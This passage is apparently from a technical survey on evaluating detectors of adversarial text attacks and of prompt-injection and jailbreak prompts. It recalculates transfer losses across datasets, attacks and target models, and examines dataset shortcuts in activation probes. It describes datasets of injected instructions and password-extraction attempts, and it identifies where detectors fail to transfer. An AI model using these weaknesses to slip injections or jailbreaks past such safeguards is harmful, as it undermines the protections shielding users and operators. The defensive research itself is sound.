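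Calderon and colleagues give an example in which a model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on each of two new domains, so the source drop is 15 in both cases. But models trained and tested on the new domains would score 80 on the first and 70 on the second. The transfer losses are therefore 5 and −5, and on the second domain the original model does better than the one trained there.

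A negative transfer loss may be noise, but it can also be real. For instance, a model trained on graduate-level mathematics might do better on elementary problems than one trained only on elementary problems.

Calderon and colleagues compared the two measures using 21 language models and seven tasks, with more than 14,000 shifts between domains such as book reviews and appliance reviews. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For models trained on a single domain of this task, the difference between home scores explained 83% of the variation in source drop, but only 6% of the variation in transfer loss. They conclude that, across the tasks, a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. They recommend reporting both measures, or the transfer loss if only one is possible.

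The exception was a task that asks for the opinion expressed about one feature of a product. Two large models lost 22 and 24 points on average in this task when the domain changed, and the home scores explained only 27% of the variation in source drop. Most of that loss was a real failure to transfer. The study did not include adversarial text, so its percentages may not hold for detectors, although the same arithmetic applies.

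*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world differences between training and test data, makes the same argument with photographs of wheat fields. A program trained to count wheat heads in Europe may do worse in North America because the plants grow closer together there, and a program trained in North America would have the same difficulty. *WILDS* adds that the two training sets should be the same size, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the effect of having more data.

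None of the *WILDS* datasets had enough labelled examples from the new setting to meet this condition. The benchmark therefore often uses a mixed training set instead, replacing some of the original examples with ones from the new setting. This can understate the reference score, because the model has to learn both settings at once. Researchers who test adversarial-text detectors can usually produce more examples by running the attack for longer.

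### How GPS works

Tuck and Verma published one of the few studies with enough results to calculate transfer losses for changes in dataset, attack and target model. Their detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), is based on the idea that an adversarial text has an unstable representation inside the target model, so hiding an important word should change the representation more than it would in an ordinary text.

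GPS first computes an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text, by averaging the vectors in the target model's last layer over all the pieces of words in the text. It then ranks the words by importance, which in the main version is how strongly small changes to a word's input vector would affect the model's loss. The loss is a measure of error, calculated here as if the model's own prediction were correct.

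GPS next masks the 20 most important words, one at a time. If *e*(T) is the embedding of the text and *e*(T∖*w*) the embedding with the word *w* masked, the sensitivity of *w* is

*s*(*w*) = 1 − cos(*e*(T), *e*(T∖*w*)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 0 means that masking the word left the direction of the embedding unchanged. In an illustration in the longer version of the paper, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" by replacing "awful" with "terrible". The sensitivity of "terrible" is 0.028, compared with 0.014 for "awful" in the original and 0.012 for the neighbouring word "severely".

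Each word now has two numbers, its importance and its sensitivity, both set to zero if the word was not among the 20. Unlike WDR, GPS keeps these numbers in word order. It feeds the sequence to a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the sequence in both directions and classifies the text as original or adversarial. The BiLSTM has about 257,000 parameters, compared with 125 million in the smaller of the two target models.

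### Results in the training configuration

The 18 configurations combine three datasets (IMDb, Yelp and AG News), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two target models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). When GPS was trained and tested on the same configuration, its accuracy averaged 88.5%. The abstract's figure of "over 85%" is true of this average, but five configurations, all with BERT-Attack, fell below 85%, and the lowest was 75.5%.

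Tuck and Verma also ran GPS with 20 randomly chosen words. Masking still moved the embeddings of adversarial texts nearly twice as far as those of ordinary texts, so the instability is not limited to the important words. But average accuracy fell to 77.5%, which means the ranking helps the BiLSTM.

The two baselines also measure how the target model responds. TextShield feeds several gradient-based measures of word importance into four LSTMs and combines their outputs. Sharp searches for the small change to the input that raises the target model's loss the most, and flags the text if the rise exceeds a fixed threshold. TextShield's average accuracy was 84.2% and Sharp's was 85.7%. GPS beat both on all six DeepWordBug configurations, but it was never the best of the three on BERT-Attack.

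### Reading the transfer table both ways

Tuck and Verma pooled several configurations for the transfer tests. When they changed the dataset, they trained on all three attacks against RoBERTa on one dataset and tested on another. When they changed the attack, they used Yelp and IMDb together, and when they changed the target model, they used all datasets and attacks.

The paper reports a home score and a score after the shift, both as F1. Because every shift appears in both directions, the missing reference score is in the opposite row. For example, the home score of the detector trained on DeepWordBug is the reference for every other detector tested on DeepWordBug. In the table below, the first two columns of GPS scores come from the paper. The third is the home score from the opposite row, and the last two are calculations that do not appear in the paper.

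| Trained on → tested on | Home score | Score after shift | Detector trained there | Source drop | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → IMDb | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| IMDb → Yelp | 0.902 | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.943 | −0.011 | 0.028 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.065 | 0.005 |
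| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.904 | −0.031 | 0.029 |
| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 | 0.844 | 0.294 | 0.195 |
| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.943 | −0.018 | 0.081 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.827 | 0.852 | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| DeBERTa → RoBERTa | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.886 | −0.028 | 0.006 |

GPS improved in four of the ten shifts when measured by source drop, but in none when measured by transfer loss. The detector trained on BERT-Attack scored 0.018 higher on DeepWordBug than on BERT-Attack, but 0.081 lower than the detector trained on DeepWordBug. The apparent gain from DeBERTa to RoBERTa is also a loss when measured by transfer loss, though the difference of 0.006 is small enough that it may be due to chance.

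The detector trained on TextFooler dropped from 0.904 to 0.839 when tested on BERT-Attack. Little of this drop is due to poor transfer, because training on BERT-Attack would have raised the score by only 0.005. Catching more of these texts requires a better detection method, since more examples of the attack would hardly help.

When a detector trained on DeepWordBug is tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 drops by 0.294 to 0.649. About a third of that drop is due to BERT-Attack being harder to detect, but the result is still a serious failure to transfer. It may be even worse than the score suggests. Elsewhere in the longer version, the reported F1 values match the F1 of the adversarial class alone. If that is also true here and the test set is balanced, a detector that flagged every text would score higher, at 0.667.

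The same arithmetic gives the following transfer losses for the two baselines.

| Trained on → tested on | TextShield | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp → IMDb | 0.016 | 0.131 |
| IMDb → Yelp | −0.010 | 0.148 |
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 0.032 | −0.001 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | −0.014 | 0.000 |
| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.078 | 0.000 |
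| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.016 | −0.001 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | −0.009 | 0.083 |
| DeBERTa → RoBERTa | 0.037 | 0.061 |

Tuck and Verma describe Sharp as especially vulnerable to changes of dataset and target model, and the transfer losses confirm this. But Sharp lost no performance when the attack changed. After training on DeepWordBug, it scored 0.839 on BERT-Attack, far above GPS in the same test. TextShield has three negative transfer losses, all small. In one case, it did slightly better on TextFooler after training on BERT-Attack than after training on TextFooler itself. This might be because training on harder examples is more effective, or it might be noise.

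### Do stronger attacks and larger models explain the asymmetries?

Tuck and Verma explain the collapse in transfer from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack by the strength of the attacks. They call DeepWordBug the weakest of the three and argue that transfer from weaker to stronger attacks is inherently limited. The score changes seem to fit this explanation. When GPS is trained and tested on the same attack, it scores highest on DeepWordBug, lower on TextFooler and lowest on BERT-Attack. Its score fell whenever it was moved to a harder attack and rose whenever it was moved to an easier one.

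However, a detector that transferred perfectly would show the same pattern. Its score would follow the home score of whichever attack it was tested on, so it would be lower on harder attacks.

The transfer losses support the explanation for only one pair of attacks. Between DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, the loss is larger when the detector moves to the harder attack (0.195) than when it moves to the easier one (0.081). Between DeepWordBug and TextFooler, the loss is nearly the same in both directions. Between TextFooler and BERT-Attack, it is larger when the detector moves to the easier attack.

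The claim that DeepWordBug is the weakest attack is also doubtful. Tuck and Verma cite their table of detection accuracies, which measures how easily detectors catch an attack, not how often the attack fools its target. Even if "weakest" means easiest to detect, the claim holds only for GPS. Averaged over the six configurations for each attack, GPS detected DeepWordBug with 92.9% accuracy and BERT-Attack with 83.2%. For Sharp the figures were 84.9% and 85.1%, and TextShield did slightly better on TextFooler than on DeepWordBug. The difficulty of a test set therefore depends on the kind of detector, which is another reason to take the reference score from a detector of the same kind.

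Another explanation is that DeepWordBug, which misspells words, leaves a different trace from BERT-Attack, which substitutes whole words. On IMDb, GPS detected DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy even when it masked random words, so it apparently does not need to find the misspellings. With BERT-Attack on the same dataset, random masking gave only 74% for RoBERTa and 61% for DeBERTa. Tuck and Verma found that accuracy on the two word-substitution attacks was higher when the importance ranking placed the altered words near the top, but they found no such correlation for DeepWordBug. A detector trained on DeepWordBug may therefore have learned a pattern that is missing from BERT-Attack texts. This doesn't explain why the same detector lost so little on TextFooler, which also substitutes whole words.

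Tuck and Verma suggest that detectors learn more general patterns from DeBERTa because it provides richer representations, with 184 million parameters to RoBERTa's 125 million. GPS still loses less when moving from DeBERTa to RoBERTa (0.006) than the other way (0.025), but the gap between the two directions shrinks from 0.087 to 0.019. Sharp also loses less from DeBERTa to RoBERTa, whereas TextShield loses 0.037 in that direction and gains slightly in the other. DeBERTa also has a different attention mechanism, so two models are too few to isolate the effect of size.

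### What the recalculation assumes

The opposite row gives a valid reference score only if both rows use the same test set. If Tuck and Verma had drawn one sample of BERT-Attack texts for the home score and another for the transfer test, comparing the two scores would only approximately cancel out the difficulty of the test set.

Sharp's results suggest that each attack's test set stayed the same when the training attack changed. Sharp learns little from its training data beyond a threshold, so its score should depend almost entirely on the test texts. It scored 0.839 on BERT-Attack whether it was trained on TextFooler, DeepWordBug or BERT-Attack, and its scores on the other two attacks also agreed to within 0.001. Sharp's scores differed widely when the dataset or target model changed, so they don't provide the same evidence for those tests.

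The comparisons probably meet the condition from *WILDS* that the training sets be the same size. Every configuration had the same number of training texts, and the two pools in each comparison combine the same number of configurations.

### The same check on WDR

Mosca and colleagues trained one WDR detector on IMDb and another on AG News, then tested both on each dataset. The IMDb detector scored 1.0 point higher on AG News than on IMDb, while the AG News detector scored 2.2 points lower on IMDb than on AG News. Comparing the two detectors on the same test set shows how much was lost in transfer, which was 0.5 points on AG News (93.6 − 93.1) and 0.7 points on IMDb (92.1 − 91.4). WDR thus transferred almost equally well in both directions, and most of the apparent asymmetry arose because the AG News test was slightly easier.

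The test sets appear to be the same here too, since FGWS has identical scores on them in both of the paper's tables. The AG News detector was trained on 600 fewer texts than the IMDb detector. With an equal number, it might have scored slightly higher on AG News, which would make the loss of 0.5 points a little larger.

We can calculate a transfer loss from the paper for only these two of the sixteen single-change results. No detector was trained on attacks against the LSTM or the CNN, so the drop of about eight points on those target models could be due to a harder test set, poor transfer or both. The same is true of the higher false-positive rates on IGA and BAE.

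There is indirect evidence that the short reviews in Rotten Tomatoes are harder than those in IMDb. FGWS and VoteTRANS, which have little or nothing to transfer, also scored 11 and 13 points lower on Rotten Tomatoes. This suggests that the harder test set explains a good part of WDR's 18-point drop. But difficulty depends on the detector, so these scores can't replace the missing reference score, which would require training a WDR detector on Rotten Tomatoes.

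## What do tests that change several components, and averages over many configurations, add?

A detector in use may have to handle a new dataset and a new attack at the same time, and perhaps a new target model too. Suppose each component has three alternatives to the one in the training configuration. Changing one component at a time then takes nine tests, and changing two or three together takes another 54. If the results of single changes predicted those of joint changes, much of this work could be avoided.

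The simplest prediction adds the separate effects. If a new dataset lowers a detector's score by 3 points and a new attack lowers it by 5, changing both should lower it by 8. If the actual drop is different, the components interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other.

### Do the effects add up?

Mosca and colleagues ran five tests that changed several components at once on each of their two WDR detectors. For three of the five, the paper also gives a score for each change on its own, which is enough to check the additive prediction. The table below shows this check, with F1 in percent. The effects and predictions are calculated from the paper's scores and do not appear in the paper itself. The ± figures are the paper's 95% confidence intervals over 30 data splits.

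| Trained on | New dataset and attack | Effect of dataset alone | Effect of attack alone | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (92.1) | AG News, BAE | +1.0 | −4.1 | 89.0 | 81.0 ± 4.3 |
| IMDb (92.1) | Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | −18.0 | −3.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 ± 5.5 |
| IMDb (92.1) | Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | −18.0 | −4.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 ± 4.3 |
| AG News (93.6) | IMDb, BAE | −2.2 | −7.2 | 84.2 | 88.1 ± 0.9 |
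| AG News (93.6) | Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | −17.8 | −6.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 ± 1.5 |
| AG News (93.6) | Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | −17.8 | −7.2 | 68.6 | 71.0 ± 1.1 |

The first row has the largest miss. Moving to AG News didn't lower the score and moving to BAE lowered it only a little, but doing both lowered it by 11 points. The detector still caught 95.4% of the attacks, so the loss came from false alarms. The estimated false-positive rate was about 10% with the new dataset, 20% with the new attack and 33% with both.

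The prediction in the fourth row is too low for the same reason that the one in the first row is too high. Both detectors lost more on news than on film reviews when BAE replaced PWWS. The detector trained on IMDb lost 4.1 points on IMDb and 12.1 on AG News, and the one trained on AG News lost 3.3 points on IMDb and 7.2 on AG News. The first prediction uses the smaller loss on film reviews, while the fourth uses the larger loss on news. FGWS also lost more to BAE on AG News (33.7 points) than on IMDb (23.9), so at least part of the interaction comes from the test texts rather than from what WDR learned.

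The near-perfect prediction in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ±5.5 interval around the observed score could easily hide an interaction of several points. The result also depends on measuring the effects in points, since effects that add up on one scale can interact on another. One could just as well say that Rotten Tomatoes multiplied the detector's shortfall from 100% by 3.3 and IGA multiplied it by 1.5. Together they would then give an F1 of about 62%, well below the observed 70.4%.

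The AG News detector did better than predicted on both Rotten Tomatoes tests. The gain over the prediction came mostly from higher recall with IGA and from fewer false alarms with BAE, so a single explanation is unlikely.

Even so, five of the six joint scores are lower than the score for either change alone. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, a study of machine learning more generally, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 training methods on 168 pairs of source and target data, using more than 100,000 models. They too found that simultaneous shifts usually did more harm than a single one. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, so single-change tests can help show which detector to prefer even when they predict its joint score badly.

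The other two joint tests for each detector used BERT on Yelp. They can't be broken down in this way because no test changed only the dataset to Yelp, but they do allow a partial check. Replacing PWWS with TextFooler raised the IMDb detector's F1 by 2.1 points for DistilBERT on IMDb and by 6.5 points for BERT on Yelp. The effect of the attack again depended on the setting, but these two settings differ in both dataset and target model, so either could be responsible.

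### Testing every combination or a chosen few

Mosca and colleagues tested 19 of the 64 possible configurations of four target models, four datasets and four attacks. These tests cover changes to one component well, but they cover few of the possible changes to several components at once. For example, no test combines a new target model with a new attack on the original dataset.

A complete grid shows every interaction and gives each component equal weight in an average, but it takes a lot of computation and some cells usually stay empty. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) limited each attack in *TCAB* to 500 queries to the target model per text, and IGA never succeeded on IMDb or on Wikipedia comments. Mosca and colleagues obtained enough IGA examples on IMDb, so an empty cell can depend on the attack's settings as well as on the dataset.

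If a full grid is too large to run, it helps to choose tests in blocks of four: the original dataset and attack, a new dataset alone, a new attack alone, and both changes together. One block is enough to measure one interaction. When a joint test is run without the two single-change tests, as on Yelp, its score doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the dataset, the attack or their interaction.

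### What is in the average of 8.96 points?

Mosca and colleagues report that WDR outperforms FGWS by an average of 8.96 F1 points over 28 results. This figure is correct, but the lead varies greatly by attack. The last column of the table below gives the FGWS scores converted to averages over both classes, assuming the published scores cover only the adversarial class.

| Attack | Results | WDR's mean lead, as printed | WDR's mean lead, FGWS converted |
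|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 14 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| TextFooler | 4 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| IGA | 4 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| BAE | 6 | 30.2 | about 19 |
| All | 28 | 8.96 | about 5.4 |

The average lead depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The six BAE results account for 72% of the total lead, and without them the average over the other 22 results is 3.2 points. On PWWS, which makes up half the results, the detectors are about equal. Weighting all four attacks equally would give an average of 11.4 points.

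The 28 results also cover only 19 distinct configurations, because nine appear in both tables, once for each WDR detector. The six BAE results, for example, come from three configurations. Counting each configuration once lowers WDR's mean lead to 8.0. Two of the 28 results come from the detectors' own training configurations, so they do not test transfer. Leaving them out raises the mean to 9.4, because WDR's lead in them is small.

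According to the text, WDR won 22 of the 28 cases and lost 5, which leaves one unaccounted for. By the printed averages, it won 23. The five losses all involve PWWS and fall on three configurations: the CNN on IMDb, DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes and BERT on Yelp.

There are other ways to summarise the same 28 results, and each answers a different question.

| Summary | Question it answers | Result for WDR and FGWS, as printed |
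|---|---|---|
| Mean | Which detector scores higher over this particular mix of tests? | WDR, by 8.96 points |
| Worst case | How low did each detector fall on any test? | 68.5 for WDR, 29.4 for FGWS |
| Wins or ranks | Which detector is usually ahead? | WDR, in 23 of 28 |
| Results by component | Where does the difference come from? | Mostly from BAE |

The mean is appropriate if the tests resemble the texts a detector will receive, but this is rarely known. The worst case suits a defender whose attacker can choose the attack, but it depends on a single score and can only get worse as a benchmark grows. Counting wins limits the effect of one extreme result, but it treats a lead of 0.5 points the same as a lead of 40.

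Some benchmarks use a compromise between the mean and the worst case. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests programs that predict trajectories, combines its scores with a geometric mean to penalise uneven performance. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary mean of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, whereas two scores of 65 have a mean of 65 by either method.

### Best in 29 of 30

The main result of the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues is that their detector, Robust Density Estimation (RDE), has the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 configurations.

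RDE takes the vector that the target model computes for a text just before choosing a class and checks whether it is typical of that class. It first reduces the vectors of the model's ordinary training texts to 100 dimensions. For each class, it then fits a bell-shaped distribution to only the most tightly grouped points, so that outliers do not distort the fit. RDE flags a new text as adversarial if it has a low probability under the distribution for its predicted class.

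RDE's only loss was to FGWS, by 86.6 to 86.7, for BERT on the short film reviews of SST-2 under the PWWS attack. Those scores are nearly equal, but at a false-positive rate of 10% FGWS caught 79.9% of these attacks and RDE only 54.3%. FGWS beat RDE on recall and F1 in five configurations, all with PWWS.

A count of wins also doesn't show how hard a dataset is for all the detectors. Against BAE on SST-2, RDE won on both target models but detected only about half of the attacks, compared with about 95% on IMDb.

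The number of wins also depends on which detectors are compared. The 29 wins include some by a simpler version of RDE that does not remove outliers. On AG News, this version had a higher AUROC than the full one in four of eight configurations.

In March 2026 Zhu and colleagues reused the benchmark to compare RTD-Guard with RDE, WDR and other detectors. RTD-Guard uses a language model originally trained to spot words that another program had replaced. It masks the five most suspicious pieces of a text and flags the text if this changes the target model's confidence in its first answer by more than about 0.3.

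RTD-Guard had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 configurations, and RDE had the highest in the other. RDE's AUROC on IMDb and AG News stayed within about two points of its 2022 values, so it fell behind mainly because it had stronger competitors. The margins were small, with RTD-Guard ahead of WDR by 1.6 points of AUROC on average. Zhu and colleagues used only BERT as the target model and left out SST-2, where every detector had done worst in 2022. Their 11 of 12 therefore comes from easier tests than the 29 of 30.

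### STAKEOUT and LAROUSSE

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, extended the same benchmark from four attacks to nine. Their version, STAKEOUT, covers BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, AG News and IMDb, for a total of 54 configurations. They repeated each test with ten random selections of harmless texts and report more than 20,000 comparisons overall. IGA failed on IMDb here too, so some configurations are missing, although the paper still counts 270 measurements per average.

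They built STAKEOUT alongside a detector called LAROUSSE. Like RDE, LAROUSSE checks whether a text's vector lies among those of ordinary texts of the same predicted class, but it does not assume that their distribution has a particular shape. The ordinary texts' vectors form a cloud of points. LAROUSSE cuts through this cloud with 10,000 random planes and records, for each, what share of a small sample of ordinary texts lies on the same side as the new text. The new text's score is the average of these shares. A text in the middle of the cloud usually has most of the others on its side, while an outlying one often has few and gets a low score.

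The main comparison is with a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, adjusted for the cloud's shape. Colombo and colleagues applied it to both the target model's last layer and its logits. They set each detector to catch 90% of attacks and report the false-positive rate, so lower is better.

| | LAROUSSE | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, logits |
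|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all tests | 32.1 ± 24.1 | 49.7 ± 25.4 | 32.3 ± 23.9 |
| RoBERTa, all tests | 29.0 ± 21.7 | 44.1 ± 22.9 | 31.9 ± 23.6 |
| AG News | 39.8 ± 21.4 | 37.2 ± 14.3 | 23.9 ± 17.3 |
| IMDb | 14.5 ± 17.3 | 30.5 ± 17.5 | 18.6 ± 18.0 |
| SST-2 | 42.8 ± 19.3 | 71.3 ± 17.5 | 52.4 ± 20.0 |

The ± figures show how widely the results vary between tests and are much too large to be margins of error for the means. A detector with a mean false-positive rate of 32% and a spread of 24 points works well in some configurations and badly in others. With BERT as the target model, LAROUSSE's false-positive rate ranged from 7.9% on a stricter variant of TextFooler to 68.9% on Pruthi, the attack that makes typing errors.

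LAROUSSE and the better Mahalanobis version are level on the overall average for BERT. But the Mahalanobis version raises far fewer false alarms than LAROUSSE on AG News and more on the other two datasets. The better choice therefore depends on whether the classifier handles news or film reviews, which the overall average doesn't show.

A large grid also shows interactions that a few tests would miss. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa lowered LAROUSSE's false-positive rate by 13.8 points on Pruthi but by only 0.9 points on BAE. Colombo and colleagues conclude that an attack may be hard to detect on one model but easier on another.

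Later papers have continued to test detectors on grids of this kind. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines three datasets, four target models and four attacks, and compares its detector with competitors including FGWS and WDR.

Testing many configurations does not necessarily make a large transfer test, however. RDE and LAROUSSE learn from ordinary texts and are fitted afresh for every dataset and target model, so their tests measure transfer to new attacks but not to new datasets or models. A trained detector such as WDR would need a much larger grid, because a detector trained on each configuration has to be tested on every configuration. The 64 configurations possible in the study by Mosca and colleagues would require 64 detectors and 4,096 scores.

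## What can training and test data share that makes a detector look more general than it is?

Even a full grid of configurations can overstate how well a detector transfers, because configurations with different names may share a feature that the detector relies on. For example, two datasets can contain some of the same texts, and two attacks can substitute different words but stop searching at the same point. A test can show that the detector relies on such a feature only if the feature changes between training and test.

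### Prompts from the same datasets

Detectors of jailbreaks and injected instructions usually learn from a mixture of published datasets, and a common way to test them is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. Prompts from each dataset therefore appear in both the training and test data. If one dataset consists of attacks and another of ordinary office emails, the detector can score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

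Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear probes, which are simple classifiers, here logistic regression, that label a prompt from a language model's internal activations. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation.

Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, leaving out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. Mosscap and Gandalf both contain attempts to extract a password, and every attempt comes after the same standing instructions to the model. Fomin merged these two datasets, which made 17 in total. The AUROC was 0.912, which is 8.4 points lower than in cross-validation.

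The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. (The AUROCs printed for Qwen-3.5-2B, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9 points.) All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores didn't reveal that the Qwen probes would transfer worse. For Gemma and Qwen, Fomin chose the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so their scores on new datasets may be slightly too high.

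Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing detectors. But the main result lowers the score of Fomin's own probes, and the code is public.

Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
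| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless office emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections) | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard (manipulated context) | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Each gap approximates the loss from transfer, because both probes are tested on the same dataset, though not on exactly the same prompts. The other datasets in the collection can also affect the result. With Enron left out, most of the emails remaining in the training data come from attack datasets, which may be why the probe flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails.

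The results also depend on the language model. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions planted in the responses of software tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

### What the pooled AUROC measures

AUROC compares the scores of malicious and harmless prompts, but six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 tests and calculated one AUROC. Pooling is a problem because each dataset's scores come from a different probe, trained on a different selection of data.

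AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe's AUROC on a single dataset is the same whether its scores tend to be high or low. That tendency can change the AUROC when scores from different probes are pooled. Suppose one probe gives 0.9 and 0.8 to two malicious prompts and 0.6 and 0.5 to two harmless ones. Another, tested on a different dataset, gives 0.4 and 0.3 to the malicious prompts and 0.2 and 0.1 to the harmless ones. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the scores are pooled, there are 16 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, and the malicious prompt scores higher in only 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

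The five probes in a cross-validation train on nearly the same mixture, so their scores should be on similar scales. Leaving a whole dataset out of training may shift the scale, which could explain part of the 8.4-point gap. Fomin's best thresholds suggest such shifts, since they ranged from 0.01 on deepset and BIPIA (a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) to 0.73 on jayavibhav.

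But some of the loss comes from a failure to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Within the six datasets that contain both, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA. On jayavibhav, F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was less than one point below F1 at the best threshold, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the 25-point loss of accuracy there.

AUROCs for individual datasets are easier to interpret than the pooled AUROC. If a dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts, a tester could leave it out together with a dataset of the other kind and score both with the same probe.

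### Dataset shortcuts

Fomin tested how easily the activations reveal a prompt's source by training two classifiers to name its dataset. The one using the raw activations was right for 89.1% of prompts. The other was right for 96.6%, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. Always naming the largest dataset would be right for about 14%.

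A probe could use this information as a shortcut, but it need not. To look for features that the probe did use in this way, Fomin defined a measure called coefficient retention. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The retention is

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ.

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight without jayavibhav, so its retention was at most 0.03. Fomin counts features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

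A valid cue can also have low retention. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts come from Mosscap, which is almost the only source of password-extraction attempts. Some of these six features may reflect Mosscap's repeated instructions, but others may reflect password extraction itself, which the probe had little chance to learn elsewhere.

Removing all 14 features hardly changed the AUROC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets with only one kind of prompt make shortcuts especially easy, since a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. But these datasets do not fully explain the gap in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets (excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious).

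Fomin tried seven ways to improve accuracy on new datasets, and none helped much:

- Setting Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero gained 0.7 points.
- Training the Llama probe against a second network that tries to name the dataset gained 0.4 points, with unstable results on individual datasets.
- Two schemes that gave small datasets more weight lost 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Balancing the attack categories lost 0.8 points, and balancing the two classes changed nothing.
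- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lost 1.75 points.

Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to recognise attacks. Despite the overall loss, recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, while it fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

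A leave-one-dataset-out test can also be too easy, because the training data may still include datasets similar to the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when he left out both. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by a point or less.

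### Phrasing, trigger words and a single harmless source

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated what such probes learn. Their probes used seven language models and trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca, together with harmful questions from one of two datasets. Accuracy on further prompts from the same sources was at least 98.8%. On new datasets, the probes caught 0–31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4–43% of those in AdvBench. They correctly passed 79–95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. (The text gives the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but the smallest in the table is 4.2.)

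So the probes classified most new prompts as harmless, whatever their content. A threshold that no longer suits the new data could produce the same pattern. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones.

More varied training data seems to help. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes of Wang and colleagues caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training dataset, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 7.5% or 29%, and Fomin's caught 42.8%. The comparison is rough because Fomin also used many more prompts and a different kind of classifier.

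Wang and colleagues then trained a much simpler detector, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. When the training and test prompts came from the same sources, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on this test is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises harmful intent. The classifier's results don't prove that the probes rely on word counts, though, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

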